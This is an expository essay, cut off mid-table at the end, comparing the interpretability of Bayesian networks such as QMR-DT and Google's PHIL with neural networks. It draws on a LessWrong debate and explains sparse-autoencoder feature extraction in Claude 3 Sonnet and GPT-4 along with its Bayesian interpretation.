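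More recent work has tested explanations on people, though with few participants and without large networks. *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that describes the path from the evidence to the answer step by step. For example, an abnormal X-ray makes it more likely that a patient has tuberculosis or lung cancer, and if tests have ruled out tuberculosis, lung cancer becomes more likely. If two paths affect each other's strength, the method presents them together.

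Their test used ASIA, an eight-node demonstration network about lung disease. They compared their own explanation with a plain statement of how the probability had changed and with an explanation from an earlier method. Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues (2020) designed that method to support clinical decisions and described it in *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness*. It sorts the important evidence by whether each piece supports the change in probability. The 25 participants all came from computing or engineering, and the researchers excluded four who had misunderstood the task or rushed through it.

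The participants rated from 1 to 5 how well each explanation helped them understand the change. The step-by-step method scored 4.1, the plain statement 3.24 and the clinical method 3.15. When asked which had helped most, they chose the step-by-step method in 27 of 41 cases. So an explanation can improve on a bare probability, although the clinical method did no better than the plain statement despite being more elaborate. But these results are people's opinions of their own understanding. The study didn't test whether they could predict what the network would do with different evidence, and it included only two experienced users of Bayesian networks.

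Factor arguments also don't scale well, because the number of paths grows extremely fast with the number of nodes. Sevilla and colleagues recommend the method for networks of around 20 nodes. In their tests on networks of up to 37 nodes, the probabilities implied by the explanations differed by 0.07 to 0.14 on average from those of the standard algorithm they were meant to explain. The explanations were much better at ranking conclusions by likelihood, with correlations of at least 0.92, than at giving their exact probabilities.

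### PHIL, a network with 1.4 million clusters

Google's PHIL (Probabilistic Hierarchical Inferential Learner) is the best-documented case of a Bayesian network with more than a million latent variables that people could browse. Datta's *PHIL*, a short announcement of a talk by a Google employee, describes it as a system that learns concepts by learning a model that explains text. Rephil, the network Google later used throughout the company, appears from its name and description to be PHIL's successor. Most of what is publicly known about how PHIL worked comes from Harik and Shazeer's patent.

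Google trained the version in the patent's screenshots on about 595 million search sessions, each consisting of everything one user typed in a day. When a session contained enough words, the system could create a new cluster that explained that session perfectly. It then adjusted the links over many rounds of training and dropped those that were too weak or improbable, so a cluster created from one person's searches survived if it helped to explain other people's.

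PHIL combines clusters with the noisy-OR rule, adjusted for the length of the text. Suppose a cluster for the 50 US states produces each state's name with probability 1/50. A page that lists all 50 would then have a probability of about 1 in 10⁸⁵. So each active cluster has an activation level, A, and produces a word with probability 1 − e^(−AW), where W is the weight of the link. With an activation of 100, each state's name appears with a probability of 86%.

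Users could explore the result through a set of web pages. One lists the largest clusters, and each cluster has its own page showing its parents, children and the words it produces. The page for "jobs job employment in job-search careers" shows that the cluster was active in about 6.4 million sessions, or 1% of the total. Its strongest child is a cluster about jobs in India, which it triggers about 6% of the time. Other children are about salaries, degree programmes and government jobs. The pages show the weights the model itself uses, so they avoid the risk that a separate explanation may describe the model wrongly.

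The clusters' names are less dependable. Harik and Shazeer call them "largely a mnemonic device", and the calculations don't use them. The page for the jobs cluster lists only one parent, CANADA, which is the designers' nickname for a node that is always active and links to every cluster. A reader who thought it referred to the country might wrongly conclude that most people looking for work online were Canadian.

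The page for the jobs cluster lists 40 children and omits another 8,020. Reading all 8,060 names at ten seconds each would take about 22 hours. Most clusters probably have fewer children, since this is one of the largest, but a cluster's full role in the model can be too much to read even when every part of it is available.

Going in the other direction, from a word to its possible causes, is easier. To save computing time, the designers limited each word or cluster to its most important parents, typically about 100. The page for the word "jobs" lists its strongest parents, and the jobs cluster accounts for about 60% of the word's occurrences. The word "in" also belongs to the jobs cluster, but its page shows that its main cause is CANADA, so it is only weak evidence that someone is looking for work.

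### What one search shows

The patent's example of a search is "palo alto restaurants". The results page reports that the query matched 8 clusters and that the system considered 6 of its 1,378,939 clusters, which took less than a thousandth of a second. One of the six was CANADA. The others were:

| First words of the cluster's name | Probability that it is active |
|---|---|
| restaurants in resturants restuarants | 0.75 |
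| san-jose ca sunnyvale | 0.68 |
| palo-alto menlo-park restaurant | 0.37 |
| restaurant san-francisco restaurants | 0.25 |
| california bay-area san-jose | 0.03 |

Anyone can see roughly how the model interpreted this search. The first cluster includes two misspellings of "restaurants". The third includes "evvia" and "straits-cafe", two restaurants in Palo Alto, so the model had learned a concept of eating out in one small city. The page also shows an estimate of how predictable each word is. "Restaurants" makes up about one in 470 words in general, but about one in 13 when the search contains "palo alto".

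The local network for this search has 8 nodes (six clusters and two search terms) and 16 links, which is as many nodes as ASIA and twice as many links. A method like that of Sevilla and colleagues could therefore probably explain this answer, although it could not handle all of PHIL.

The million other clusters still affect how far a person can trust the result. PHIL first makes a rough estimate for the clusters that could have produced the words in the text, starting from the words and moving up through their parents, instead of calculating a proper probability for all 1.4 million. If a cluster's estimate is below 0.05, PHIL treats it as inactive and never re-evaluates it. So when a cluster is missing from the page, the user can't tell whether the full model would also have excluded it or the rough estimate was wrong.

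The system takes other shortcuts. It sets each cluster's activation to the number of words in the text that the cluster could have produced, instead of inferring it. One alternative to loopy belief propagation searches for a few highly probable combinations of active clusters and ignores the rest. The designers say they often stop this search early on longer texts to save time. None of these shortcuts is unreasonable, but the page shows only the resulting probabilities, with no estimate of how far they are from the exact ones.

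It is also unclear which cluster a user should ask about. The page for the word "jobs" lists more than 20 clusters, including ones for teaching jobs, summer jobs, jobs in Germany and working from home. To find out whether a text is about employment, a user would need the probability that at least one of these clusters is active, which can't be calculated from their separate probabilities alone. In the Palo Alto search, the three restaurant clusters have probabilities of 0.75, 0.37 and 0.25, so the probability that at least one is active could be anything from 0.75 to 1. PHIL could in principle estimate this probability, but the page doesn't show it.

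This partly answers the LessWrong reader who asked how anyone would know which node means X. In PHIL, a user can find candidate clusters by looking up words, and Harik and Shazeer suggest using a list of pornographic words to find the clusters that a children's search engine should avoid. But a word list finds only clusters that use those words, so it can't rule out others on the same subject. The patent includes screenshots of the clusters but no tests of whether people agree about what the clusters mean.

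### Correcting the model, and changing the world

The clearest evidence that PHIL's structure was useful to its designers is that it helped them find and correct a mistake. When they trained the model on searches and applied it to web pages, it often labeled most pages as partly about song lyrics. Verbs are rare in searches, and many of them appear in searches for lyrics, so the model associated ordinary verbs with songs.

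The designers changed the links from CANADA to each word to match how common the word is on web pages. This repair used explaining away: once CANADA was a good enough explanation for most verbs, the lyrics cluster no longer had to account for them. Harik and Shazeer say that this often gave better results, though they don't report figures. The repair required knowing what one special node was for and how the noisy-OR rule divides responsibility for a word, but not understanding all 1.4 million clusters.

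The model's links are a poor basis for answering questions about interventions, such as what people would type if they had no interest in salaries. Harik and Shazeer describe the links as if they were causal, since a person who thinks of one concept is then likely to think of another, but the direction of the links has little to do with the order of anyone's thoughts. To prevent loops, the system numbers all clusters and lets each one link only to clusters with higher numbers. Every few rounds of training, it renumbers them so that larger clusters come before smaller ones, and it reverses links where necessary.

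Reversing a link changes its weight so that the two clusters still occur together about as often as before. Suppose cluster A is active in 2% of sessions, cluster B is active in 0.5%, and A triggers B with a weight of 0.1. They then occur together in about 0.2% of sessions. If the link is reversed, B must trigger A with a weight of 0.4 to give the same result.

The direction of an arrow makes little difference to someone who wants to know what a search is about, but it changes the answer to a question about interventions. Removing all interest in salaries affects how often people think about jobs if the arrow runs from salaries to jobs, but not if it runs the other way. Because cluster size sets the direction, the answer would depend on which of the two clusters happened to be larger. In QMR-DT, by contrast, the arrows run from diseases to symptoms because of what doctors know about disease,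 so it makes sense to ask which symptoms would disappear if a treatment worked.

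## Does a Bayesian model's readability come from its structure or from its labels?

QMR-DT's calculations do not use the names of its diseases. If someone replaced each name with a code number, every probability would stay the same, but no doctor could act on the results. Bayesian networks may therefore owe much of their reputation for transparency to the names people give the nodes.

### Wentworth's argument

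In the LessWrong post *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, John Wentworth (2022) starts with a network of the kind Judea Pearl made famous. The season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either can make the sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. This network looks very easy to interpret. Its mathematics would be the same if the labels described Wentworth's sleep instead, with the season affecting the room temperature and how much he exercises, both affecting how well he sleeps, and his sleep affecting his productivity the next day.

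The names could also be random strings. In Murphy's version of the sprinkler network, a user who sees wet grass can calculate that the probability of rain is 71%. With random names, the same user would calculate that the probability of "qv7" given "x2k" is 71%. The model's structure and probabilities would be the same, but the user couldn't tell from the names that the result was about rain.

Wentworth says that interpretability is about connecting names to things in the world, though he grants that this isn't the network's job. A typical success in interpreting a neural network would be to find a neuron that responds reliably and specifically to trees. The equivalent for a Bayesian network would be to cover up the names and work out which node stands for trees. Wentworth thinks this is just as hard, and that a node already named "tree" needs the same check as the neuron. He sees one advantage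 in neural networks, which is that their variables come without names, so nobody is tempted to assume they know what the variables mean.

The two tasks aren't quite the same, however. An article in Transformer Circuits Thread compares reverse-engineering a neural network to recovering the meaning of a computer program from its memory. The engineer has to divide the memory into variables before working out what each one represents. A Bayesian network is already divided into variables. "qv7" is a single variable with its own probability table, whatever it stands for, whereas a neural network's features aren't separated in advance. Still, a person might divide the Bayesian model differently. PHIL, for example, links the word "jobs" to more than 20 clusters.

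Random strings also hide names that a user would normally have, since the observed variables are named in the data. If QMR-DT lost only its disease names, a doctor could probably restore many of them from the symptoms each disease causes. PHIL names its clusters in much the same way, from the words they produce.

### What the structure adds

One reader accepted that a large mass of Bayesian nodes would be hard to read but thought neural networks were still much worse. A Bayesian network's answers come from an inference algorithm that combines many local constraints, while a neural network can carry out almost any kind of computation. The reader argued that more structure leaves less room for dangerous computations and gives people less to inspect.

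Suppose researchers discovered that a neural network was running a known Bayesian inference algorithm on a large Bayesian network inside it. That would be a major advance, even if they couldn't interpret the inner network's nodes. People who use a Bayesian network directly know its structure and inference algorithm from the start.

The point holds even when the names are random. A user who reads that "qv7" has a probability of 71% knows what kind of quantity this is, how evidence should change it and which nodes are directly connected to it. A neuron's activation of 0.71 has no such rules. One counterargument in the thread is that neural networks and Bayesian networks are both circuits that limit which parts can affect each other directly. This is true of the graphs, but it leaves out the inference algorithm. Approximation is a more serious limitation, since a 71% that PHIL displays may not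 be the probability the model implies.

Structure can be useful even to people who don't know what the variables mean. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* considers a network whose output depends on whether three independent conditions all hold. If each condition holds for one input in a thousand, all three hold for one in a billion. Finding one such case by trying random inputs would take about a billion tries on average, but someone who knows the structure can estimate the three rates separately from some tens of thousands of inputs and multiply them. The center expects the structure of real networks to be far too complex for people to understand fully, but still hopes to use it for such estimates.

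### Whether fewer variables would help

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in a review of Wentworth's post that its title was too strong. Suppose a problem takes N unlabelled parameters with deep learning but only M with a probabilistic program, a model written as code that includes random choices. If M is 5 and N is 5,000, the probabilistic program is obviously easier to interpret. If M is a trillion and N is a quadrillion, it may still be technically easier, but people can't understand either model. At one minute per parameter, checking a trillion parameters would take more than eight million person-years, so the thousandfold difference in size would hardly matter.

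M also may not be much smaller than N. Another reader expected flexible probabilistic programs to need about as many parameters as neural networks. This reader thought a much smaller model is possible only if people already understand the process very well, as in some physics experiments, or if the data are so noisy that a simple model captures all there is to learn.

The discussion produced little evidence either way. One reader noted that Wentworth had compared a small causal diagram with an image-recognition system, which does a different job. A researcher in program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, mentioned Deep3, a system that had matched the best character-level language models of its day without deep learning. But the researcher didn't know whether such methods worked at the scale of the leading models.

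Nathan Helm-Burger, in a reply to another reader, Alex Khripin, imagined the best possible case, in which someone magically converts a neural network into a Bayesian network with a billion nodes and accurately describes each node in a few paragraphs. Helm-Burger thought this would be more interpretable, but not nearly enough to trust the network with critical decisions. His intuitive guess was that if such trust required 1,000 units of progress, the conversion would provide between 1 and 5. Even accurate descriptions of the nodes would leave the interactions between them unexplained.

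### Meanings that people build in

Tan Zhi Xuan, who works on probabilistic programming, distinguished structural interpretability from naming interpretability in comments on the post. A model is structurally interpretable if its parts, and the ways they can combine, make sense to people. It has naming interpretability if its variables have informative names. Xuan conceded that many methods for learning Bayesian networks or programs produce uninformative names. In practice, though, most of these programs are structurally interpretable, because the learning method's designers choose which building blocks it can use.

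In one of Xuan's examples, a learning method describes a series of measurements over time by combining components that people chose in advance. Whatever combination it learns, a user can analyse it to see whether the series probably has a linear trend, a repeating cycle or a sudden change. The method learns which components are present, but people have already defined what "repeating cycle" means. Another example is a model by Lake and colleagues that represents handwritten characters as short programs.

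Xuan also listed much larger systems that are too complex for any one person to understand but, in Xuan's view, far more interpretable than learned neural models. They include the Unity game engine, which simulates the physical world; Pixar's RenderMan, which simulates how light forms an image; and GLEAMviz, which simulates epidemics across whole societies. These systems are good evidence that a huge model can be readable. However, people designed and wrote them, so they don't show that a learned model of that size would remain readable. Xuan acknowledged that program synthesis was still at a very early stage in producing anything similar.

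Byrnes replied to Xuan that he was willing to believe in structural interpretability for handwritten characters, but doubted that it would work for a model of the whole world. Such a model would have to include everything from the usual colour of tyres to strategies for solving mathematical problems, and might be a billion times more complicated. He also asked how anyone would find English names for the intuitions of a great physicist. Xuan had pointed to early work on the naming problem, in which language models restore meaningful names to deliberately obscured code.

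Byrnes (2025), in *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*, extends the objection to models that people write by hand. A programmer could enter the fact that tyres are usually black, but would then have to add that some are other colours and that muddy ones don't look black. With enough such facts, the code would become practically unreadable because the world is complicated. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023) similarly attributes most of the difficulty of interpreting neural networks to what they learn about rather than how they store it.

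This can't be the whole explanation, because the same task can have one solution that is easy to understand and another that is hard. One of Byrnes's critics mentioned a small neural network that had learned modular arithmetic, the kind people use to add hours on a clock. The network used Fourier transforms, a method for breaking signals into waves, although the obvious program is much simpler. Byrnes answered that the simple program has no unlabelled parameters, which would never be true of a system that performs real-world tasks. He suggested that a fairer comparison would be between an image classifier with 100 million weights and one with five million lines of code and a million nonsense variable names. He thought the code would be only a little easier to understand.

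### Comparing hand-built models with learned ones

Several readers complained that Wentworth was comparing the wrong things, because people who call Bayesian networks interpretable usually mean networks whose nodes an expert has chosen to match human concepts. One reader added that a neural network would be interpretable too if someone chose the meaning of each neuron in advance and set the weights to match. In this reader's view, deep neural networks are hard to interpret because they are learned.

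Wentworth answered that the comparison has to be between systems that can do the same tasks. He argued that logic and probability can in principle solve any problem that deep learning can, but not if a person has to write the whole structure by hand, so they would need to learn their structure too. He extended his argument to large programs written by people. Their variables often stop matching what they supposedly represent, and many common bugs are of this kind. But he accepted that the problem is much worse when a system of the same size generates its own variables.

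PHIL falls between QMR-DT and a neural network. Its designers chose how its clusters interact, so its structure is partly interpretable, but they didn't choose what the clusters stand for.

Wentworth's title is therefore too strong. A Bayesian network, even a learned one, has separate variables and known rules for combining them, which a neural network doesn't provide. But he is right about the narrower claim that neither these rules nor a variable's name establishes what the variable stands for.

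### Good predictions under the wrong name

Khripin's comment was about a hand-written program that detects trees by looking for green pixels. Anyone who reads the program can predict that it will fail in a deciduous forest in winter, so Khripin called it interpretable but not robust. Wentworth called it uninterpretable, because anyone who interprets it as a tree detector is wrong. They mostly disagreed about what "interpretable" means. The program's structure is readable, and reading it shows that the name "tree detector" is misleading.

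Khripin also described fitting a model to a physical system. It was trivial to guarantee that the predictions of a linear or simple nonlinear model would change smoothly, and always in the same direction, where there were no data, but guaranteeing this for a sufficiently complex neural network took considerable effort.

A learned latent variable can have a misleading name with no visible sign. Steinhardt, in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, calls a model mis-specified if no setting of its parameters matches the true distribution of the data. His simplest example is a straight line fitted to the curve y = x². The best line has a slope of 1 when the x values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but 5 when they are spread evenly between 2 and 3. More data from the same range doesn't help, because the curve has no single true slope.

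Steinhardt says that calling a variable "the utility function" doesn't make it one. A latent variable may have a true value that a wrong model fails to recover. Economists, for example, infer how much consumers value different drinks from what they buy. If hot weather makes people choose cold drinks and the model leaves out temperature, its estimates of their preferences can be systematically wrong. The model might attribute the effect to another recorded factor that varies with temperature, or its estimates might become less certain.

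This can happen even when the model fits its data perfectly. Suppose all shoppers have the same tastes, and each drink they buy is cold with probability 0.9 in a hot week and 0.1 in a cool week. The data cover many shoppers who each bought three drinks within one week, and half of them came in a hot week. The model has no variable for the weather. Instead, it has a yes-or-no latent variable for each shopper, "likes cold drinks", which affects all three purchases.

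The best fit is that half of the shoppers like cold drinks and choose them 90% of the time, while the others choose them 10% of the time. This reproduces the frequency of every possible sequence of purchases. Now consider a shopper whose first two drinks were cold:

| | Model's prediction | Actual frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Shopper likes cold drinks | 98.8% | no such difference between shoppers |
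| Third drink is cold, same week | 89% | 89% |
| Next drink is cold, in a later cool week | 89% | 10% |

We can correct the variable's name to "the weather was hot" without changing any number or arrow in the model. Inspecting the model or these data could not show which name is right. Purchases by the same shoppers over several weeks would show it, because a taste should last from one week to the next. No setting of the original model's parameters would fit data of that kind, so the model is mis-specified in Steinhardt's sense.

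Steinhardt proposes a similar test, in which a value for a latent variable is good if it leads to good predictions in many situations, including hypothetical ones. If a value passes, any aspect of the variable that someone could measure in one of those situations must match reality. He admits it is unclear how to train a model to pass this test, since nobody normally observes the hypothetical situations.

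Readers disagreed about how much of the problem comes from mis-specification. One blamed limited data, which can lead to wrong conclusions even when the model is correct. Another argued that a sufficiently capable system would try other kinds of model and soon replace the line with a curve. That would fix the line example, but in the drinks example even an ideal learner would have no reason to prefer one name to the other until it had data from more than one week per shopper. Two models can also make identical predictions with different latent variables, and *Natural latents* studies when those variables can be translated between models.

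Statisticians have partial remedies. *Causal Inference with Latent Variables* (Imai, 2021) discusses models that explain several measurements by one hidden factor, such as depression. Statisticians can't tell from the model alone whether the factor really causes other things or only summarizes the measurements, but VanderWeele and Vansteelandt have derived a test of the causal interpretation. Labelled examples can also help. Chen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2021) proved that inferring hidden labels from unlabelled data alone adds bias when the model is mis-specified, and found a correction that removes this bias in certain cases. *The purpose of an estimator is what it does* (Andrews, Chen and Tecchio, 2025) shows that different fitting methods can estimate different quantities when a model is wrong and the data impose more conditions than it can satisfy.

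QMR-DT has these problems too. If a patient has a disease that isn't among its 534, the network has to attribute the symptoms to the diseases it does include, and it may give one of them a high probability. But a doctor can order a test for the suspected disease and discover the error. No such test exists for most of PHIL's clusters, because nothing outside the model determines whether the cluster "jobs job employment in job-search careers" was really active in someone's search.

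## How are millions of features extracted from a network, and are they Bayesian latent variables?

Researchers have to find a neural network's variables before they can label them, and the obvious candidates are the neurons. Some neurons are easy to label, such as the curve detectors in the early layers of the image-recognition network InceptionV1. Easily labelled neurons seem to be rare in language models. Templeton and colleagues inspected 50 random neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet and found that a typical neuron responded to several unrelated kinds of text, so no single label would fit it. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

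### Superposition

One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. A layer with 1,000 neurons has 1,000 dimensions, which fit only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another. If the directions only need to be almost at right angles, the number that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 3%, where 100% means they are identical.

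Features with overlapping directions interfere with each other. When one is active, every feature that overlaps with it seems slightly active too. This does little harm if the features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active, because overlapping features are then seldom active together.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that this happens in small networks. They trained a network to compress five features of differing importance into two numbers and then restore them. When the features were always active, the network kept only the two most important. When they were rarely active, it stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. A purely linear network, which cannot filter out interference, kept only the most important features however rarely the features were active. Elhage and colleagues warned that it is very unclear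 what to conclude about real networks, and some researchers dispute that superposition explains much about them.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition is right, the meaningful variables are directions, and there may be far more of them than neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches for them in two steps. For each token, it takes the layer's activations, a list of numbers x, and its encoder computes a value for every feature:

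fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of weights for feature i, bᵢ is a single number, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activations by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by its value:

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

The directions d₁ to dₙ are the dictionary, and c is a constant list of numbers. Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

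‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty of strength λ that favours having few active features. The directions need a fixed length, such as 1, because otherwise the SAE could avoid the penalty by making the values tiny and the directions long. The SAE learns its features during training, without a list chosen in advance.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and three features, with directions 120 degrees apart:

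d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron's activation changes whenever any of the three features is active, so it is polysemantic. Suppose also that the encoder uses the same three directions as its weights, and that bᵢ and c are zero. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 2, the activations are (2, 0). The encoder computes 2 for feature 1 and −1 for each of the others, and ReLU sets the two negative values to zero. The decoder then gives 2 × d₁ = (2, 0), which equals the original activations.

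Without the penalty, this answer would not be unique. The three directions add up to zero, so values of 3, 1 and 1 would also reconstruct (2, 0) perfectly. But with λ = 0.2, the penalty is 0.4 for the first answer and 1.0 for the second, so the SAE's loss is lower for the first.

The penalty also leads training to produce feature values that are too low. For feature 1, a value of 1.9 gives a loss of 0.39, slightly less than the 0.40 for the true value of 2. Researchers call this shrinkage, and Templeton and colleagues believe it significantly harms SAEs. Gao and colleagues avoided it by dropping the penalty. Their encoder, called TopK, keeps the k largest values for each token and sets the rest to zero.

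### The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic first found readable features in a one-layer language model, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a model people used. In May 2024 it published results for Claude 3 Sonnet, and in 2026 it also released them as a preprint. Templeton and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of increasing size on the model's middle layer.

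| Features in the dictionary | Dead features | Live features | Features for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 11.7 million | 11 |

The last column shows feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones. Larger dictionaries also contained some features with no counterpart in smaller ones, including a group about earthquakes.

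Many features were surprisingly abstract. The Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the researchers trained the SAE only on text. Another feature responds to the misspelled variable name "rihgt" in three programming languages but not to the same typo in ordinary English. It also responds to division by zero and other invalid operations, so the researchers concluded that it represents coding errors in general.

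The researchers tested the error feature's label by changing the feature's value while the model was running, a technique called steering. When they set the feature to a high value on correct code, the model made up an error message. When they set it to a strongly negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the bug. This is good evidence that the model uses the feature roughly as its label suggests. But the researchers chose this feature because it looked interesting, so the result doesn't show how many of the other millions would pass such a test.

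The features also weren't just individual neurons. For 82% of the features sampled from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

### What the dictionaries leave out

Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. A concept was more likely than not to have its own feature only if it made up at least about one in N tokens of the training text, where N is the number of live features. For the largest dictionary, that threshold is about one token in 12 million.

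By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features. Templeton and colleagues think even this one layer probably has orders of magnitude more features than they found. They estimate that finding all the features in every layer would take much more computing power than training the model did.

A dictionary can represent a concept that has no feature of its own, because several features can describe it together. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. If someone searches the labels for a rare concept and finds nothing, the SAE may still represent it, and so may the model.

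All three dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. Whether the unexplained part matters depends on what it does in the network. Gao and colleagues tested this on GPT-4 with their dictionary of 16 million features, trained on 40 billion tokens. They replaced the activations of one layer with the SAE's reconstruction of them and measured how well GPT-4 still predicted text.

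The reconstruction preserved 98.2% of the layer's contribution by one common measure. But this measure compares the reconstruction with setting the whole layer to zero, which damages the model so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues preferred to estimate how much computing power it would take to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 did with the reconstruction in place of the layer's output. It would take only 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4, so the dictionary clearly missed something important.

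They had more success preventing dead features. Up to 90% of the features died in tests without any countermeasures, compared with 7% in the final dictionary. Two changes accounted for most of the improvement. They started each feature with the same direction in the encoder and the decoder, and they added a training objective that used dead features to predict whatever the live ones had failed to reconstruct.

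A larger dictionary may not remove the remaining error. The errors of SAEs of different sizes followed a smooth curve, and the curve fitted better when it included some error that would remain at any size. Gao and colleagues suggested that the activations might contain noise, or structure that isn't a sum of a few directions. They also reported that many features, especially in GPT-4, still responded to more than one kind of thing.

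A perfect reconstruction also would not prove that the features were the right ones. An SAE with an unlimited dictionary could give every possible list of activations its own feature. It would then reconstruct everything with one active feature at a time, but we would learn nothing from those features.

### The Bayesian model behind the loss

In 1996, Olshausen and Field used almost the same loss as the SAE's in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* to explain why certain cells in the visual cortex respond to edges at particular positions and angles. They described patches of nature photographs, 16 by 16 pixels each, as sums of 192 learned patterns. They minimised the squared error plus a penalty for spreading the activity over many patterns, a method called sparse coding. Most of the learned patterns looked like short edges, much like the ones the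 cells respond to. Their follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), focused on codes with more patterns than the data have dimensions, as in an SAE.

A caption in the 1996 paper mentions that the cost can also be read as the negative logarithm of a prior probability. This is the link between the two traditions, and the derivation takes only a few steps. Suppose that features with unknown strengths f₁ to fₙ produce the activations, with some random noise:

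x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + noise

If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² in each dimension, the probability of seeing x, given the strengths, is proportional to exp(−‖x − x̂‖²/2σ²). Suppose also that the strengths are independent of one another and never negative, and that each has a prior probability proportional to exp(−βfᵢ). Small strengths are then more likely than large ones, and the average strength is 1/β. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the product of the two:

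exp(−‖x − x̂‖²/2σ² − β(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ))

The most probable strengths are the ones that make this expression as large as possible. That is the same as making the following as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + 2σ²β(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

This is the SAE's loss, with λ = 2σ²β and without the constant c. In the three-feature example, λ = 0.2 corresponds to a noise variance of 0.1 and an average feature strength of 1. Replacing the penalty with TopK corresponds to a prior that rules out more than k active features.

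So an SAE's features are latent variables in a Bayesian model. The model's graph has two layers, like QMR-DT's, with an arrow from every feature to every activation. But the numbers in the prior don't represent anyone's beliefs. Templeton and colleagues chose λ because, at that setting, low losses tended to go with readable features, not because they had estimated the noise.

### What the prior assumes

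The derivation shows what an SAE assumes. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, point out that the penalty treats every token separately. In Bayesian terms, this means assuming that the features active on one token give no information about those active on the next, and that about as many features are needed at the end of a text as at the beginning.

Neither assumption fits language models. Lubana and colleagues found that the 500 preceding tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in a token's activations, and that activations became more complex later in a text. They argue that, with this added complexity, an SAE with too few active features can describe very similar activations with different sets of features, which may be one cause of feature splitting. Their alternative first predicts each token's activations from the earlier ones, then extracts sparse features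 only from the remainder.

SAEs for image networks also treat neighbouring parts of an image as independent. Shuffling the activations across parts would only reorder the features an SAE finds, and its loss would stay the same. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* that this assumption causes features to cover only scattered pieces of an object. They changed the prior so that neighbouring parts tend to share features, while still allowing for small details. In tests on artificial data with known features, the new prior recovered those features more reliably in 288 of 300 settings. On a real image network, it produced features that matched whole objects and regions better, although the reconstructions lost some fine detail.

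The same activations can therefore yield different features under different priors (and, as a later section discusses, even when only the training run differs). This also applies to PHIL, but its assumptions are written down as a probabilistic model, whereas an SAE's are implicit in its loss.

### Features as topics

*Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (Girrbach and Akata, 2026) connects SAEs to topic models, a family of Bayesian models that explain each document as a mixture of topics. In the classic version, latent Dirichlet allocation, each topic is a list of words with probabilities. To produce a word, the model picks a topic from the document's mixture and then a word from that topic.

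Girrbach and Akata replace the words with small pushes in different directions. A document's embedding, the list of numbers a network uses to represent it, is the sum of many pushes plus noise. Each push has a topic drawn from the document's mixture, a direction close to that topic's own direction, and a strength. They assume that the pushes are small and numerous, all pushes from one topic point the same way, and the total strengths of different topics are independent. With suitable priors, the most probable mixture and total strength again minimise the SAE's loss.

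One step in this argument is loose. The model is simplified by assuming that κ, which controls the total strength of the pushes, is large, but κ is later set to 1 to obtain the usual penalty. The shorter derivation above doesn't need this step, but it doesn't involve topics either. So the mathematics is consistent with reading features as topics but doesn't require it.

The practical results are more convincing. Girrbach and Akata trained SAEs with 3,072 features on document embeddings, worked out which words went with each feature and merged similar features into topics. In one test, a language model had to find the one word in six that didn't come from a given topic. With 50 topics, it was right 54% of the time for the SAE topics, averaged over five collections of text, compared with 45% for topics from the best of eight other topic models and about 17% for guessing. Merging features also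 addresses the problem of scale, since a user can start with 50 broad topics and look up the features behind one of them.

They conclude that features are themes that jointly describe an embedding, and that nobody should expect each one to work as a separate control for steering. Other researchers have had trouble steering models with SAE features. But the derivation covers only how an SAE fits its dictionary, not what the network's later layers do with a direction, so it can't show that steering will fail. The code error feature seems to be both a theme and a working control.

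### Where the likeness ends

An SAE gives a single value for each feature, with no measure of uncertainty. Suppose features 1 and 2 in the example both have strength 2 and feature 3 is inactive, so the activations are (1, 1.73). Raising all three strengths by the same amount, for example to 3, 3 and 1, leaves the activations unchanged, so only the prior can favour one of these sets over another. With the noise and average strength given earlier, the posterior probability that feature 3 has a strength above 0.5 is about 22%. Its most probable strength is zero, and a user who saw only that value would think the feature was absent.

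PHIL, by contrast, can assign a cluster a 37% probability of being active. An SAE value of 0.37 would mean that a feature was weakly active, not that it was probably inactive.

An SAE doesn't reliably find the most probable values either. Olshausen and Field searched for the best strengths separately for each image, improving them step by step. An SAE's encoder instead computes all the values in one pass. Statisticians call the resulting loss of accuracy the amortisation gap. The table shows this gap for the example, with λ = 0.2.

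| True strengths | Activations | Most probable values | Encoder's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 1.9, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0 |
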